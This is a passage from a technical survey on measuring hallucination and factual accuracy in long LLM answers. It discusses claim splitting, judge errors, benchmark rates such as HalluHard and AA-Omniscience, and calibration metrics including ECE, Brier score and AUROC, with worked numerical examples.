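Changing the evidence source had the largest effect. When the researchers checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article, precision fell by about twenty points for every model that wrote at length. The article passages supported only two fifths of the claims that web results had supported, while web results supported nearly all the claims that the passages did. Most of the drop therefore comes from facts missing from the Wikipedia passages. *MedScore* (2025) likewise finds that scores for medical answers depend greatly on the verification method.

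The audit also shows that the relevance filter, which lowered precision by 4 to 15 points, is too strict. Among the claims on which the annotators agreed, the filter was correct for 99% of those it kept but only 55% of those it removed.

Splitting an answer into claims is another source of variation. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same answers twice, the two runs produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. Different lists can still be accurate, because a paragraph can be split faithfully in many ways. Bouchard and colleagues checked 410 extracted claims by hand and found that one misstated the answer, 13 needed more context, and only three claims had been missed. But *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that splitting a claim into a different number of pieces changes the score. For example, an answer with one true statement and one false one has a precision of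 1/2, and splitting the true statement into three claims raises it to 3/4.

Repetition has the same effect. In a biography of Jessie Mae Brown Beavers, VeriScore twice credited the claim that she was a community leader. The splitting model can also introduce errors or remove ones that were in the answer. In an example from *DecMetrics*, the splitting model would write the correct birth date for Lanny Flaherty, giving the answer credit it had not earned. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found that only 86% of the pieces produced by one splitting method followed from the original claim. It warns that a higher FActScore does not necessarily mean a method splits claims better.

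Some answers contain no claims to score. Amatya and colleagues gave these answers a precision of zero, which greatly lowered the precision of one trained version that replied in a few words. On the varied questions it was 10%, but 78% when answers without claims were left out.

The scores also depend on the judge, and some judges are too lenient. In *VetScore* (2026), a study of answers to veterinary questions, experts found that almost half of the claims were not verified by the excerpts provided. Some open-weight models judged only about 20% to be unverified. Gemini 3.6 Flash came closest to the experts.

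Two judges with similar accuracy may also disagree about which claims are wrong. Godbole and Jia compared GPT-4-turbo with Bespoke-7B, a much smaller model built for fact-checking. The two models had balanced accuracies (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 76% and 77%. Yet on 5 of 14 datasets, they agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them rejected. On a set of expert questions, GPT-4-turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones, while Bespoke-7B's figures were nearly the reverse.

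All five judges relied heavily on how much wording a claim shared with the document. They tended to reject supported claims that paraphrased the document and to accept unsupported claims that copied most of its words. This penalizes a model for putting things in its own words.

Length also affects precision, though not because of a fault in the scoring. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and scored them all with BAFE. Precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. Their experiments suggest that the model uses its most reliable facts first and then turns to less certain ones. When one model writes longer answers than another, the difference in their precision therefore partly reflects length, unless researchers ask both for the same number of words.

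### When rankings hold

The scores may still be useful for ranking models. Rajendhran and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between VeriFastScore and VeriScore in the average scores of 12 models, which supports this use.

Lee and colleagues' equations show when this defense works. The measured precision is

> (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true precision + (1 − specificity)

where "true" means what people would find on the same evidence. If sensitivity and specificity are the same for every model, and the checker is better than chance, a model with a higher true precision also gets a higher expected score. Only the gaps shrink. With the sensitivity of 60% and specificity of 98% from the earlier example, a true gap of ten points appears as a gap of about six.

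Rankings can also stay the same when K changes. Between K = 5 and K = 29, F1@K for biographies fell by more than 0.1 for most of the models that Amatya and colleagues compared, but the models' order did not change. Large differences can also remain when a different model does the grading. When the researchers regraded TruthfulQA, a set of short questions, with another model, up to a third of the grades changed, but the two trained versions that had done far worse than the rest still did.

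Factuality scores can rank models wrongly if the checker makes different errors on different models. Suppose that 60% of model A's claims and 55% of model B's are supported. Model A paraphrases more, so the checker accepts only 70% of its supported claims, against 85% of B's. If the checker rejects 95% of unsupported claims from both models, A's measured precision is 44% and B's is 49%, so the worse model scores higher. Godbole and Jia found uneven errors of this kind. On one set of news texts, GPT-4-turbo overstated the room for improvement by 7.3 points for small models but by only 0.8 for large ones.

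They also tested rankings directly by checking whether a judge and human annotators agreed on which pairs of models differed significantly. On average, GPT-4-turbo got 26% of the pairs wrong and Bespoke-7B got 20% wrong. No judge reversed a significant difference, but the judges sometimes missed a real difference or found one where the human labels showed none. Such mistakes are still a serious problem for anyone trying to show that a new training method works.

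The correlation of 0.94 is weak evidence about such close comparisons. The 12 models were far apart, with a clear gap between commercial and open-weight models, yet the two methods did not rank them identically. The correlation also cannot reveal any mistakes that VeriFastScore learned from VeriScore.

Amatya and colleagues' models had much closer scores, and their ranking was less stable. Two trained versions had slightly lower precision than the original model when VeriScore searched the web, but higher precision when it used Wikipedia, and the increase was significant for one of them. When only relevant claims were counted, one version's small gain in F1@K was statistically significant at K = 20 but not at K = 23. Godbole and Jia advise researchers who report that one model hallucinates less than another to check the judge's verdicts by hand on claims from both models.

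## How often instruction-tuned models get facts wrong in long answers

Faulty checking is only one reason that published error rates differ so much. The news site Aigazine reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2, in its slower "thinking" mode, got 0.8% of its claims wrong in the company's own tests. On the research questions in HalluHard, an independent benchmark, 75% of the same model's claims failed. Both figures could be correct, because the tests used different prompts and different standards for what counts as a failure.

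### What a rate counts

A hallucination rate is the number of failures divided by the number of units graded, and both numbers depend on the unit chosen, such as a claim or a sentence. Bouchard and colleagues graded the same biographies twice, once claim by claim and once sentence by sentence. Both times, a language model compared the text with the person's Wikipedia article.

| Model | Claims right | Sentences right |
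|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.2% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.3% | 46.2% |
| Llama 4 | 68.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.7% | 34.7% |

GPT-4o therefore gets 21% of claims wrong, or 47% of sentences. A sentence with several claims is more likely to contain an error than a single claim is to be wrong. If errors were independent, sentences of about two and a half claims each would produce gaps of this size. The two rates aren't fully comparable, though, because the researchers dropped subjective claims from the first column but kept every sentence in the second. Some sentences may have been marked wrong because of an opinion that Wikipedia doesn't support.

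The share of answers with at least one error would be higher still. Answers in this study contained about 25 claims each. If 79% of claims are right and errors are independent, only about one biography in 340 would be free of errors. Errors probably cluster in the biographies of obscure people, so more of the others would be free of errors, but most biographies would probably still contain a mistake.

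Some rates also account for the severity of errors. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations, using an AI grader with web access, and found at least one major error in 5.8% of responses. That is about seven times the share of claims that were wrong. The response rate is the relevant one for deciding whether to rely on a single answer, and the claim rate for estimating how many false statements a model adds to a large collection of text.

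The error rate also depends on how researchers combine answers. Suppose a model writes one answer with 10 claims, of which 1 is false, and another with 40 claims, of which 12 are false. Pooling the claims gives an error rate of 13 out of 50, or 26%. Averaging the two answers' separate rates, 10% and 30%, gives 20%. FActScore averages, so each claim in a short answer has more weight than each claim in a long one. If a model's longer answers are less accurate, averaging gives a lower error rate than pooling.

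### HalluHard

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) designed *HalluHard* to be difficult even for strong models. They note that the GPT-5 models' hallucination rate on LongFact had fallen to around 1%, even without web access. Their benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One legal question asks whether a witness at a mechanic's assault trial may testify that the mechanic had talked of visiting his mother in a distant city. Another model plays the user and asks the tested model two follow-up questions, one after each answer, so each conversation has three turns.

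Each question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. A program running on GPT-5-mini takes up to five claims from each answer and searches the web for the source cited for each claim. Where necessary, it reads the full text, including PDFs, whereas SAFE and VeriScore rely on search snippets. It then decides whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model correctly cites the paper that introduced SimpleQA but says that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

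This standard is stricter than truth, because a true statement fails if it cites the wrong paper. HalluHard's rates therefore probably overstate the share of statements that are false, although nobody has measured by how much. Sampling a fixed number of claims stops long answers from dominating the total. Fan and colleagues argue that it also keeps models from gaining an advantage by writing short, uninformative answers, but a model that made only five safe claims per answer would still get a low rate.

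For programming questions, the judge looks at the whole response. It fails the response if the code installs a package that does not exist, imports something that does not exist, or calls a function that does not exist or does not accept the arguments given. The programming rate is thus a share of responses, while the other three are shares of claims. The paper's results for two leading models, in percent, are:

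| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, with search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 |

The paper's best-known result is that Opus 4.5 hallucinates about 60% of the time without search and 30% with it. These figures are averages over four fields, three measured by the share of claims that are hallucinated and one by the share of responses. Across the three fields measured by claim, search lowers the rate from 71% to 31% for Opus 4.5 and from 61% to 46% for GPT-5.2.

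The results date from February 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released several newer models since. The results are now more useful for learning what affects the error rate than for estimating how often current models are wrong.

### Invented sources and misreported ones

Without search, 38.6% of Opus 4.5's claims on research questions and 28.1% of GPT-5.2's had a faulty reference. With search, the figures fell to 7.0% and 6.4%, respectively.

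Reporting a source's contents correctly was harder than citing a real source. A claim counts as a hallucination if its reference is faulty or its content is unsupported, so the overall rate minus the share with faulty references gives the share of claims that cite a real source but misreport it. With search, that share fell from 45% to 23% for Opus 4.5 but only from 47% to 46% for GPT-5.2. Nearly all of GPT-5.2's improvement on research questions therefore came from citing papers that exist.

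Fan and colleagues offer two explanations. First, many papers are mainly available as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links in their search results. Second, the two models chose different sources. GPT-5.2 found more research papers, while Claude cited more encyclopedic pages, which it could presumably read. Claude's lower rate may therefore be partly due to easier sources.

A reader who only checks that a cited paper exists will miss most of these errors. Fan and colleagues suggest that models have had far more opportunity to learn titles, because titles are repeated across the web while a paper's details often appear only in its full text. They found a similar pattern in code, where models misused functions more often than they imported or installed packages that did not exist.

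### What raises and lowers the rate

Web search seems to help most when a fact is on a page that is easy to find. In OpenAI's biography tests from 2025, web access cut the share of false claims by about three quarters. On HalluHard's research questions, it cut GPT-5.2's rate of false claims by less than a third.

In HalluHard, the error rate was higher with search in two cases, by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 on law and by 3.3 points for Opus 4.5 on programming. Each rate is based on at most 1,500 claims or 600 responses, so differences of this size could easily arise by chance and are weak evidence that search does harm. They do suggest that search helped these models little on those questions.

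Google's FACTS benchmark shows a much larger difference between scores with and without search, but this does not measure what search adds because the closed-book and search parts ask different questions. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Opus 4.5 answered 30.6% of the closed-book questions and 73.2% of the search questions correctly. GPT-5 scored 55.8% and 77.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and 83.8%. Opus was not necessarily wrong on the other 69.4% of closed-book questions, because it may have declined to answer many of them.

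Models get a higher share of facts wrong when the subject is obscure, as *WildHallucinations* found for names without a Wikipedia page. Fan and colleagues studied obscurity in a separate experiment with 350 short questions. Some were about real but little-known things, such as works by minor artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Others had the same wording but were about artworks and papers the researchers had invented. Models tended to decline the questions about invented works but give wrong answers about the obscure real ones.

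The researchers' explanation is that an invented title matches nothing in the training data, while an obscure real one has left a few traces, enough to make the subject seem familiar but not to supply the details. HalluHard's website, *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, calls this a "dangerous middle zone" in which models fill the gaps with the most likely details. This explanation fits the models' behavior, but it is a hypothesis because the researchers did not inspect the training data. A model's refusal to describe a made-up person is therefore poor evidence that it will be careful about a real but obscure one.

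Larger models usually make fewer errors than smaller ones from the same family. The average hallucination rate on HalluHard without search was 85% for GPT-5-nano, 76% for GPT-5-mini and 72% for GPT-5. It also fell from Claude Haiku 4.5 (80%) to Sonnet 4.5 (66%) and Opus 4.5 (60%). In Bouchard and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o was clearly more accurate than GPT-4o mini, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was only one point ahead of the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash on biographies and was two points behind it on science and geography.

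Newer models are often better too, though not always. HalluHard's average fell from 72% for GPT-5 to 59% for GPT-5.2, both without thinking. In OpenAI's own tests, however, the share of incorrect claims rose from 1.1% for GPT-5 to 1.5% for GPT-5.1 before falling to 0.8% for GPT-5.2, all in thinking mode. Successive models differ in training data and methods as well as size, so such comparisons cannot isolate the effect of any one change.

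Reasoning before answering helps some models. It lowered the average hallucination rate on HalluHard from 72% to 65% for GPT-5 and from 59% to 54% for GPT-5.2, but DeepSeek scored about the same with reasoning (77%) as without it (76%). Increasing the reasoning effort does not reliably lower the rate further. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting.

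Fan and colleagues think longer answers cancel some of the benefit. As Opus 4.5's effort rose from low to high, the number of different sources it cited on legal questions grew from 734 to 1,073, and each additional source is another it could misreport. GPT-5.2 also cited more sources as its effort rose, yet its error rate at high effort was the lowest of the four, so writing more does not necessarily make a model less accurate per claim.

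The response-level error rate rises with the number of claims even if every claim is equally reliable. The claim-level error rate rises only if the additional claims are less reliable than the others, as Zhao and colleagues found for GPT-4o's longer biographies.

Errors can also carry over from one answer to the next. Between 3% and 20% of the faulty references in HalluHard's first turn reappeared later in the conversation, and error rates in the fields that require citations tended to rise with each turn. A likely reason is that the model's input includes its earlier answers, which it uses as evidence. The error rate fell in programming, and Fan and colleagues attribute this to the questions becoming narrower. A conversation might begin with a request for a whole program and end with a question about a single function.

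### What OpenAI reports about GPT-6 Astra

The HalluHard paper predates the current models. OpenAI reports its own figures for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, but they are hard to interpret.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on real ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. OpenAI measured how often the new model's response contained any error and how often it repeated the reported one. Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures, and the improvement was greatest at the fastest settings, which use little reasoning. The section on this test does not state how many conversations it used, who or what graded the responses, or whether the models could search.

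OpenAI warns that it chose these conversations because they are prone to errors, so the rates should be much higher than in everyday use. The choice may also make Astra look better than it is. An older model is known to have failed in each conversation. If Sol was one of those models, a new model just as error-prone overall would still tend to do better on this set, because its errors would fall in different places.

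OpenAI's launch announcement gave a single hallucination rate for each model, 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement and found that the figures had changed within hours to 2% and 9.4%, then changed back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points. Noise of even two points would be about half of Astra's 4.2% rate. Astra's rate is 66% lower than Sol's by the original figures and 79% lower by the temporary ones.

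Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. Without knowing the unit, the prompts and the search setting, nobody outside the company can tell whether Astra's error rate of 4.2% is better or worse than the 0.8% reported for GPT-5.2.

### Short questions and refusals

Many of the hallucination rates in the news come from short-answer tests in which a model can decline to answer. These rates can mean something very different from rates for long answers.

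*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of the most widely used tests. The paper objects that many tests reward guessing, so its own penalizes wrong answers but not refusals. The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. A model that declined every question would score 0, the same as one that was right and wrong equally often.

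The benchmark also has a hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the web page for the current version, defines as

> wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to give the right answer, not how often it answers wrongly across all questions. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model on the original version of the test, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. The 86% applies only to the 43% of questions that GPT-5.5 did not get right, so it was wrong on about 37% of all questions.

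In the latest results, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on version 1.1, at 68%, and a net score of 46, so it answers about 22% of the questions wrongly. If all its other responses are partial or declined, the formula gives a hallucination rate of around 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11% and the highest net score, 54, which together imply that it gets about 59% of the questions right and about 5% wrong. It gives fewer correct answers than Fable but declines far more often when it doesn't know.

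Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on this test, at 4%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, so a low rate alone does not show that a model knows much.

Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview on a multilingual test of factual knowledge illustrate how many rates can come from the same answers. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web version of part of the model's system card, reports that 12.1% of the answers were incorrect and 55.2% were "Unsure". If the remaining 32.7% were correct, the model was wrong on

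- 12% of all questions,
- 18% of the questions it did not get right, which is the AA-Omniscience rate if there were no partial answers, and
- 27% of the questions it answered.

A claim-level rate for long answers is most comparable to the 27% figure, because the total excludes claims that the model leaves out. *Honesty & Hallucinations* describes the model's behavior as well calibrated, but a high number of refusals cannot establish that.

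Models that are cautious on short questions may be less cautious in long answers. Fan and colleagues found that models declined to answer much more often in their short-question experiment than in open-ended answers. For example, a model may decline to give a painter's date of birth when asked for it directly, but include one when asked for the painter's biography.

### Which rates can be compared

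The table collects rates for which the unit, prompts and search setting are known. Dates are those of publication.

| Model | Rate | Share of | Prompts | Search | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21% | Claims | Biographies | Off | 2026 |
| GPT-4o | 47% | Sentences | The same biographies | Off | 2026 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 3.7% | Claims | Biographies | Off | 2025 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.0% | Claims | Biographies | On | 2025 |
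| GPT-5.2 thinking | 75.3% | Claims with citations | HalluHard, research | Off | February 2026 |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 52.6% | Claims with citations | HalluHard, research | On | February 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | Claims with citations | HalluHard, research | Off | February 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 29.6% | Claims with citations | HalluHard, research | On | February 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.7% | Responses | HalluHard, programming | Off | February 2026 |
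| GPT-5.5 | 86% | Questions not answered correctly | AA-Omniscience, version 1 | Off | 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | Questions not answered correctly | AA-Omniscience, version 1.1 | Off | Late 2026 |

Readers can compare the four rows for HalluHard's research questions across models, and with and without search, but not with the programming row, because its unit is a whole response. The two rows for gpt-5-thinking show the effect of search on biographies, and the two for GPT-4o show the effect of changing the unit.

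GPT-4o's 21% and gpt-5-thinking's 3.7% are both shares of claims in biographies written without search. The newer model is probably more accurate, but the size of the gap is uncertain because different teams did the grading. In Amatya and colleagues' tests, switching the evidence from the web to Wikipedia was enough to move precision by about twenty points.

The two AA-Omniscience rows come from different versions of the test. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores. The hallucination rate should have changed much less, because it excludes correct answers and models were presumably getting most of the removed questions right. Most of the difference between 86% and 11% is therefore real. It measures how often the two models guess when they do not know the answer, so it does not show which would write the more accurate biography.

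## What calibration means for an answer with many claims

A hallucination rate measures how often a model makes errors, but not which claims are wrong. The model's confidence could identify those claims if it is low for them. In a long answer, researchers can test this using one confidence score for the whole answer or a separate score for each claim, and the two tests can give opposite results for the same text.

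### Two definitions

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* defines calibration for long answers in two ways. The first concerns the answer's factuality score, which is the share of its claims that are true. A model has response-level calibration if, for every β between 0 and 1,

> Pr(the answer's score is y, given that the model assigns y a probability of β) = β

The second concerns single claims, each with a label of 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. A model has claim-level calibration if

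> Pr(the claim's label is y, given that the model assigns y a probability of β) = β

This is the same test as for weather forecasts: of the claims given a probability of 0.8, 80% should be true.

Taken literally, the response-level definition requires a probability for every possible score, which most confidence measures don't provide. The paper's experiments test a weaker condition, which compares the average confidence across an answer's claims with the share of those claims that are true. Answers with an average confidence of 0.7 pass the test if, on average, 70% of their claims are true.

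### ECE, Brier score and AUROC

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the claims into bins of similar confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compare each bin's mean confidence with the share of its claims that are true:

> ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of claims in bin b, N is the total number of claims, acc_b is the share of claims in the bin that are true, and conf_b is the bin's mean confidence. An ECE of 0.1 means that confidence and accuracy differ by ten percentage points on average.

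The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each claim's confidence p and its label y:

> Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Lower is better for both. AUROC, where higher is better, measures whether true claims get higher confidence than false ones. Take one true claim and one false claim at random, and count a tie as half a success:

> AUROC = Pr(p_true > p_false) + ½ × Pr(p_true = p_false)

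Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can push its ECE toward zero by giving every prediction the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. The Brier score is harder to game because its expected value is lowest when each confidence equals the actual probability. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all would not change it.

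### Ten claims, scored both ways

Suppose a model writes an answer with ten claims. It gives a confidence of 0.9 to five claims, three of which are true, and 0.5 to the other five, four of which are true. Its mean confidence is 0.7, and seven of the ten claims are true, so the answer as a whole looks perfectly calibrated.

The claim-level scores are much worse. In both groups, confidence is off by 0.3, in opposite directions:

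> ECE = 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.5| = 0.30

> Brier score = (3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 + 5 × 0.25) / 10 = 0.29

AUROC compares each true claim with each false one, so seven true claims and three false ones make 21 pairs. The true claim has the higher confidence in 3 pairs and the lower in 8, and the other 10 are ties. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (3 + 5) / 21, or 0.38, which is worse than guessing. A reader who dropped the five claims at 0.5 would lose four true claims and only one false one, and the share of true claims would fall from 70% to 60%.

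The table compares these confidences with two alternatives for the same ten claims.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five claims, 0.5 for the others | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| 0.7 for every claim | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 for the first five, 0.8 for the others | 0 | 0.20 | 0.62 |

Giving every claim a confidence of 0.7 makes the model perfectly calibrated, but the confidences are then useless for finding errors. The last row replaces each confidence with the share of claims in its group that are true. This also brings the ECE to zero, so ECE alone can't distinguish the last two rows. But the last row keeps the difference between the groups, so the Brier score improves a little further and the AUROC rises above one half.

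ECE also depends on the bins. If one bin held all ten claims, the first row's ECE would be zero, because the average confidence equals the share of claims that are true. Narrow bins avoid this but contain fewer claims, so chance affects each bin more. Even if every claim had a 70% chance of being true, exactly seven out of ten would be true only about 27% of the time. Researchers therefore calculate ECE over thousands of claims from many answers.

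### Confidence as a distribution over scores

A single confidence of 0.7 for the ten-claim answer would be as ambiguous as the one for the Kalai biography. It is right as the expected share of true claims but far too high as the chance that all ten are true. If the model's original confidences were right and the errors independent, that chance would be 0.9⁵ × 0.5⁵, or about 2%.

*Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single number with a distribution to remove the ambiguity. The model assigns a probability to each possible score, so it can be 30% confident that an answer is 70% correct and 2% confident that it is flawless. The ten original confidences imply roughly these probabilities. The paper also treats correctness as a distribution, because graders may disagree about the quality of a long answer.

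In their experiments, GPT-4 graded most of the answers, on a scale with steps such as 0 to 5. The tested models supplied confidence distributions by grading their own answers repeatedly, or the researchers derived the distributions by comparing several answers to the same question. To measure calibration, they calculated an ECE for each possible score s and weighted it by how often that score occurred:

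> ECE-M = Σ Pr(score = s) × ECE(s)

They added two other measures. The first is the correlation, across answers, between the expected scores under the model's distribution and under the grader's. The second, selective F1, combines precision and recall in picking out answers that reach a chosen score.

In tests of five models on three sets of questions and on news summaries, no single measure was enough. One method put nearly all its probability on the lowest score for every long answer. On ASQA, a set of factual questions, its ECE-M was 0.28, better than the 0.33 for a method that repeatedly asked the model whether its answer was true. But its correlation with correctness was almost zero, and its selective F1 was zero.

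Such a method can get a respectable ECE-M. Suppose there are six possible scores and the answers are spread evenly over the top five. A method that gives those five scores no probability is off by 0.2 for each of them, so its ECE-M is only 0.2, even though it predicts the lowest score for every answer. On the news summaries, the same method's ECE-M was 0.77, presumably because most summaries got the same score.

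Selective F1 has a different weakness. It favors models that write many good answers, even if their confidence is poorly calibrated. GPT-3.5-turbo had the highest selective F1 of the five models on ASQA, but also the worst ECE-M and the lowest correlation.

This approach suits qualities of the whole answer, such as coherence. It is less useful for finding factual errors, because an answer with seven true claims out of ten gets the same score whichever three are false. GPT-4's grades could also reflect relevance and helpfulness, so a grade of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of the claims are true.

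### What averaging hides

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* tested whether models appear better calibrated when evaluated on whole answers than on individual claims. Seven open models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families answered prompts from FActScore, LongFact and WildHallucinations. GPT-4o split the answers into claims and checked them against Wikipedia and Google Search results. The researchers measured confidence in each claim in five ways, then averaged over the claims in an answer to get its overall confidence. The whole-answer and claim-level evaluations therefore use the same claims, labels and confidences.

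The paper lists ECE at both levels for the three smallest models, which makes 45 comparisons across the prompt sets and confidence measures. Claim-level ECE was higher in 41 of them, and the difference was less than 0.01 in the other four. The table gives some of the results for biographies.

| Model | Confidence measure | Claim-level ECE | Response-level ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Consistency across answers | 0.100 | 0.056 |
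| Qwen2 7B | Consistency across answers | 0.109 | 0.054 |
| Mistral 7B | Consistency across answers | 0.137 | 0.085 |
| Mistral 7B | P(true), with the topic given | 0.248 | 0.083 |
| Mistral 7B | Rating from 0 to 10 | 0.445 | 0.414 |

Averaging hides errors only when they go in opposite directions, as in the ten-claim example. Mistral's P(true), the probability it gives to the word "True" when asked about a claim, seems to have been too high for some claims and too low for others in the same biography. Averaging over the biography removes most of this error. Only about 40% of Mistral's claims were true, and its ratings, unlike P(true), were presumably far too high for most of them, so there was little underconfidence to offset the overconfidence.

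The problem also affected larger models. With consistency-based confidence, claim-level ECE ranged from 0.063 to 0.137 across the seven models and three prompt sets. The paper acknowledges that there is no accepted threshold for good calibration, but cites earlier work in which well-calibrated models had an ECE of about 0.01.

The paper also reports higher Brier scores for claims than for responses, but this comparison is much weaker evidence. A response's label is a fraction, such as 0.7, which the confidence can match exactly. A claim's label is always 0 or 1, so some squared error remains even if the confidence is ideal. When every claim in the ten-claim example gets 0.7, the response-level Brier score is 0 and the claim-level score is 0.21, even though calibration is perfect at both levels. Llama 3 8B's Brier scores on biographies are 0.178 for claims and 0.033 for responses, and they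 would differ considerably even without any miscalibration.

Claim-level ECE can hide errors too, because each bin mixes claims from different answers. Suppose a model assigns 0.7 confidence to equally many claims about celebrities and obscure people, and 90% of the claims about celebrities are true but only 50% of those about obscure people are. The bin as a whole is perfectly calibrated, but the model's confidence is 20 percentage points too high for the claims about obscure people.

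### AUROC across answers and within one answer

Differences in difficulty between prompts can also inflate AUROC when researchers pool the claims from all answers. Researchers can instead compare only claims from the same answer and then average the results. Someone reading a single biography needs this within-answer AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates true claims from false ones within an answer.

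AUROC pooled across answers can be much higher than AUROC within each answer. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives an example with two questions and ten responses to each, which applies equally to two biographies with ten claims each. In the first biography, nine claims are true and all ten have a confidence of 1. In the second, one claim is true and all ten have a confidence of 0. The pooled AUROC is 0.9, but the AUROC within each biography is 0.5 because all its claims have the same confidence. The confidence scores show which biography is more reliable, but they don't help a reader find the false claim in the first or the true one in the second.

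*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), a study of repeated attempts at the same problems, splits the pooled figure into two parts. Applied to claims, its formula is

> pooled AUROC = λ × within-answer AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-answer AUROC

where λ is the share of true–false pairs in which both claims come from the same answer. In the two biographies, 18 of the 100 pairs do, so λ is 0.18. It shrinks quickly as the number of answers grows. With 500 biographies of similar length and accuracy, only about one pair in 500 comes from the same biography, so within-answer comparisons contribute almost nothing to the pooled figure.

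FActScore's prompts cover five levels of fame, so a confidence measure that only detected how famous someone is could get a good pooled AUROC. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* reports an AUROC of 0.83 for Llama 3 8B on biographies, using consistency-based confidence. Since this figure pools the claims from all the biographies, it doesn't establish how well the model separates true from false claims within a single biography.

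The drop can be substantial. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes a program that estimates whether a whole response is correct. Its AUROC was 0.863 across all questions but 0.726 among responses to the same question. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns that pooling easy and difficult test sets can reverse the ranking of two confidence measures.

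*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) measured AUROC within long answers for more than 50 models. The tasks have exact solutions that a program can check unit by unit, such as each number in the result of a matrix multiplication. For many models, the within-answer AUROC for single units was between 0.45 and 0.7, so confidence was often little better than chance at identifying the wrong units. Pooled AUROC was clearly higher when the unit was a whole line, such as a row of the matrix. These results are free of checking errors, but the tasks mostly test calculation and careful copying. Models may do better or worse at judging their knowledge of people and places.

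Papers use "macro" to mean different things. In *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, macro calibration is the calibration of whole responses. Amit and colleagues' macro-AUROC pools individual units from all responses, while their micro-AUROC compares units within one response. Elsewhere in machine learning, a macro-average is usually the unweighted mean of the groups' scores, which is closer to Amit and colleagues' micro-AUROC.

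### When the truth labels are wrong

All of these measures assume that the checker's verdicts are correct. Suppose that in the ten-claim example, the checker wrongly rejects two of the four true claims with confidence 0.5, perhaps because they are obscure and a search finds no evidence for them. These two errors lower the ECE from 0.30 to 0.20 and raise the AUROC from 0.38 to 0.60, which makes misleading confidences look useful.

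More often, one would expect rejected true claims to make a model look overconfident. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, calculate the size of the effect with the equation that Lee and colleagues use for measured precision, applied to predictions with the same confidence. With the sensitivity of 60% and specificity of 98% from the earlier VeriScore example, a perfectly calibrated model would get these results:

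| Confidence | Claims that are true | Claims the checker accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 8% |

If each confidence level had the same number of claims, the measured ECE would be 0.19, although the true ECE is zero. The distortion is greatest for the claims with the highest confidence. Checking more claims doesn't remove it, and taking a majority vote among several checkers generally doesn't either.

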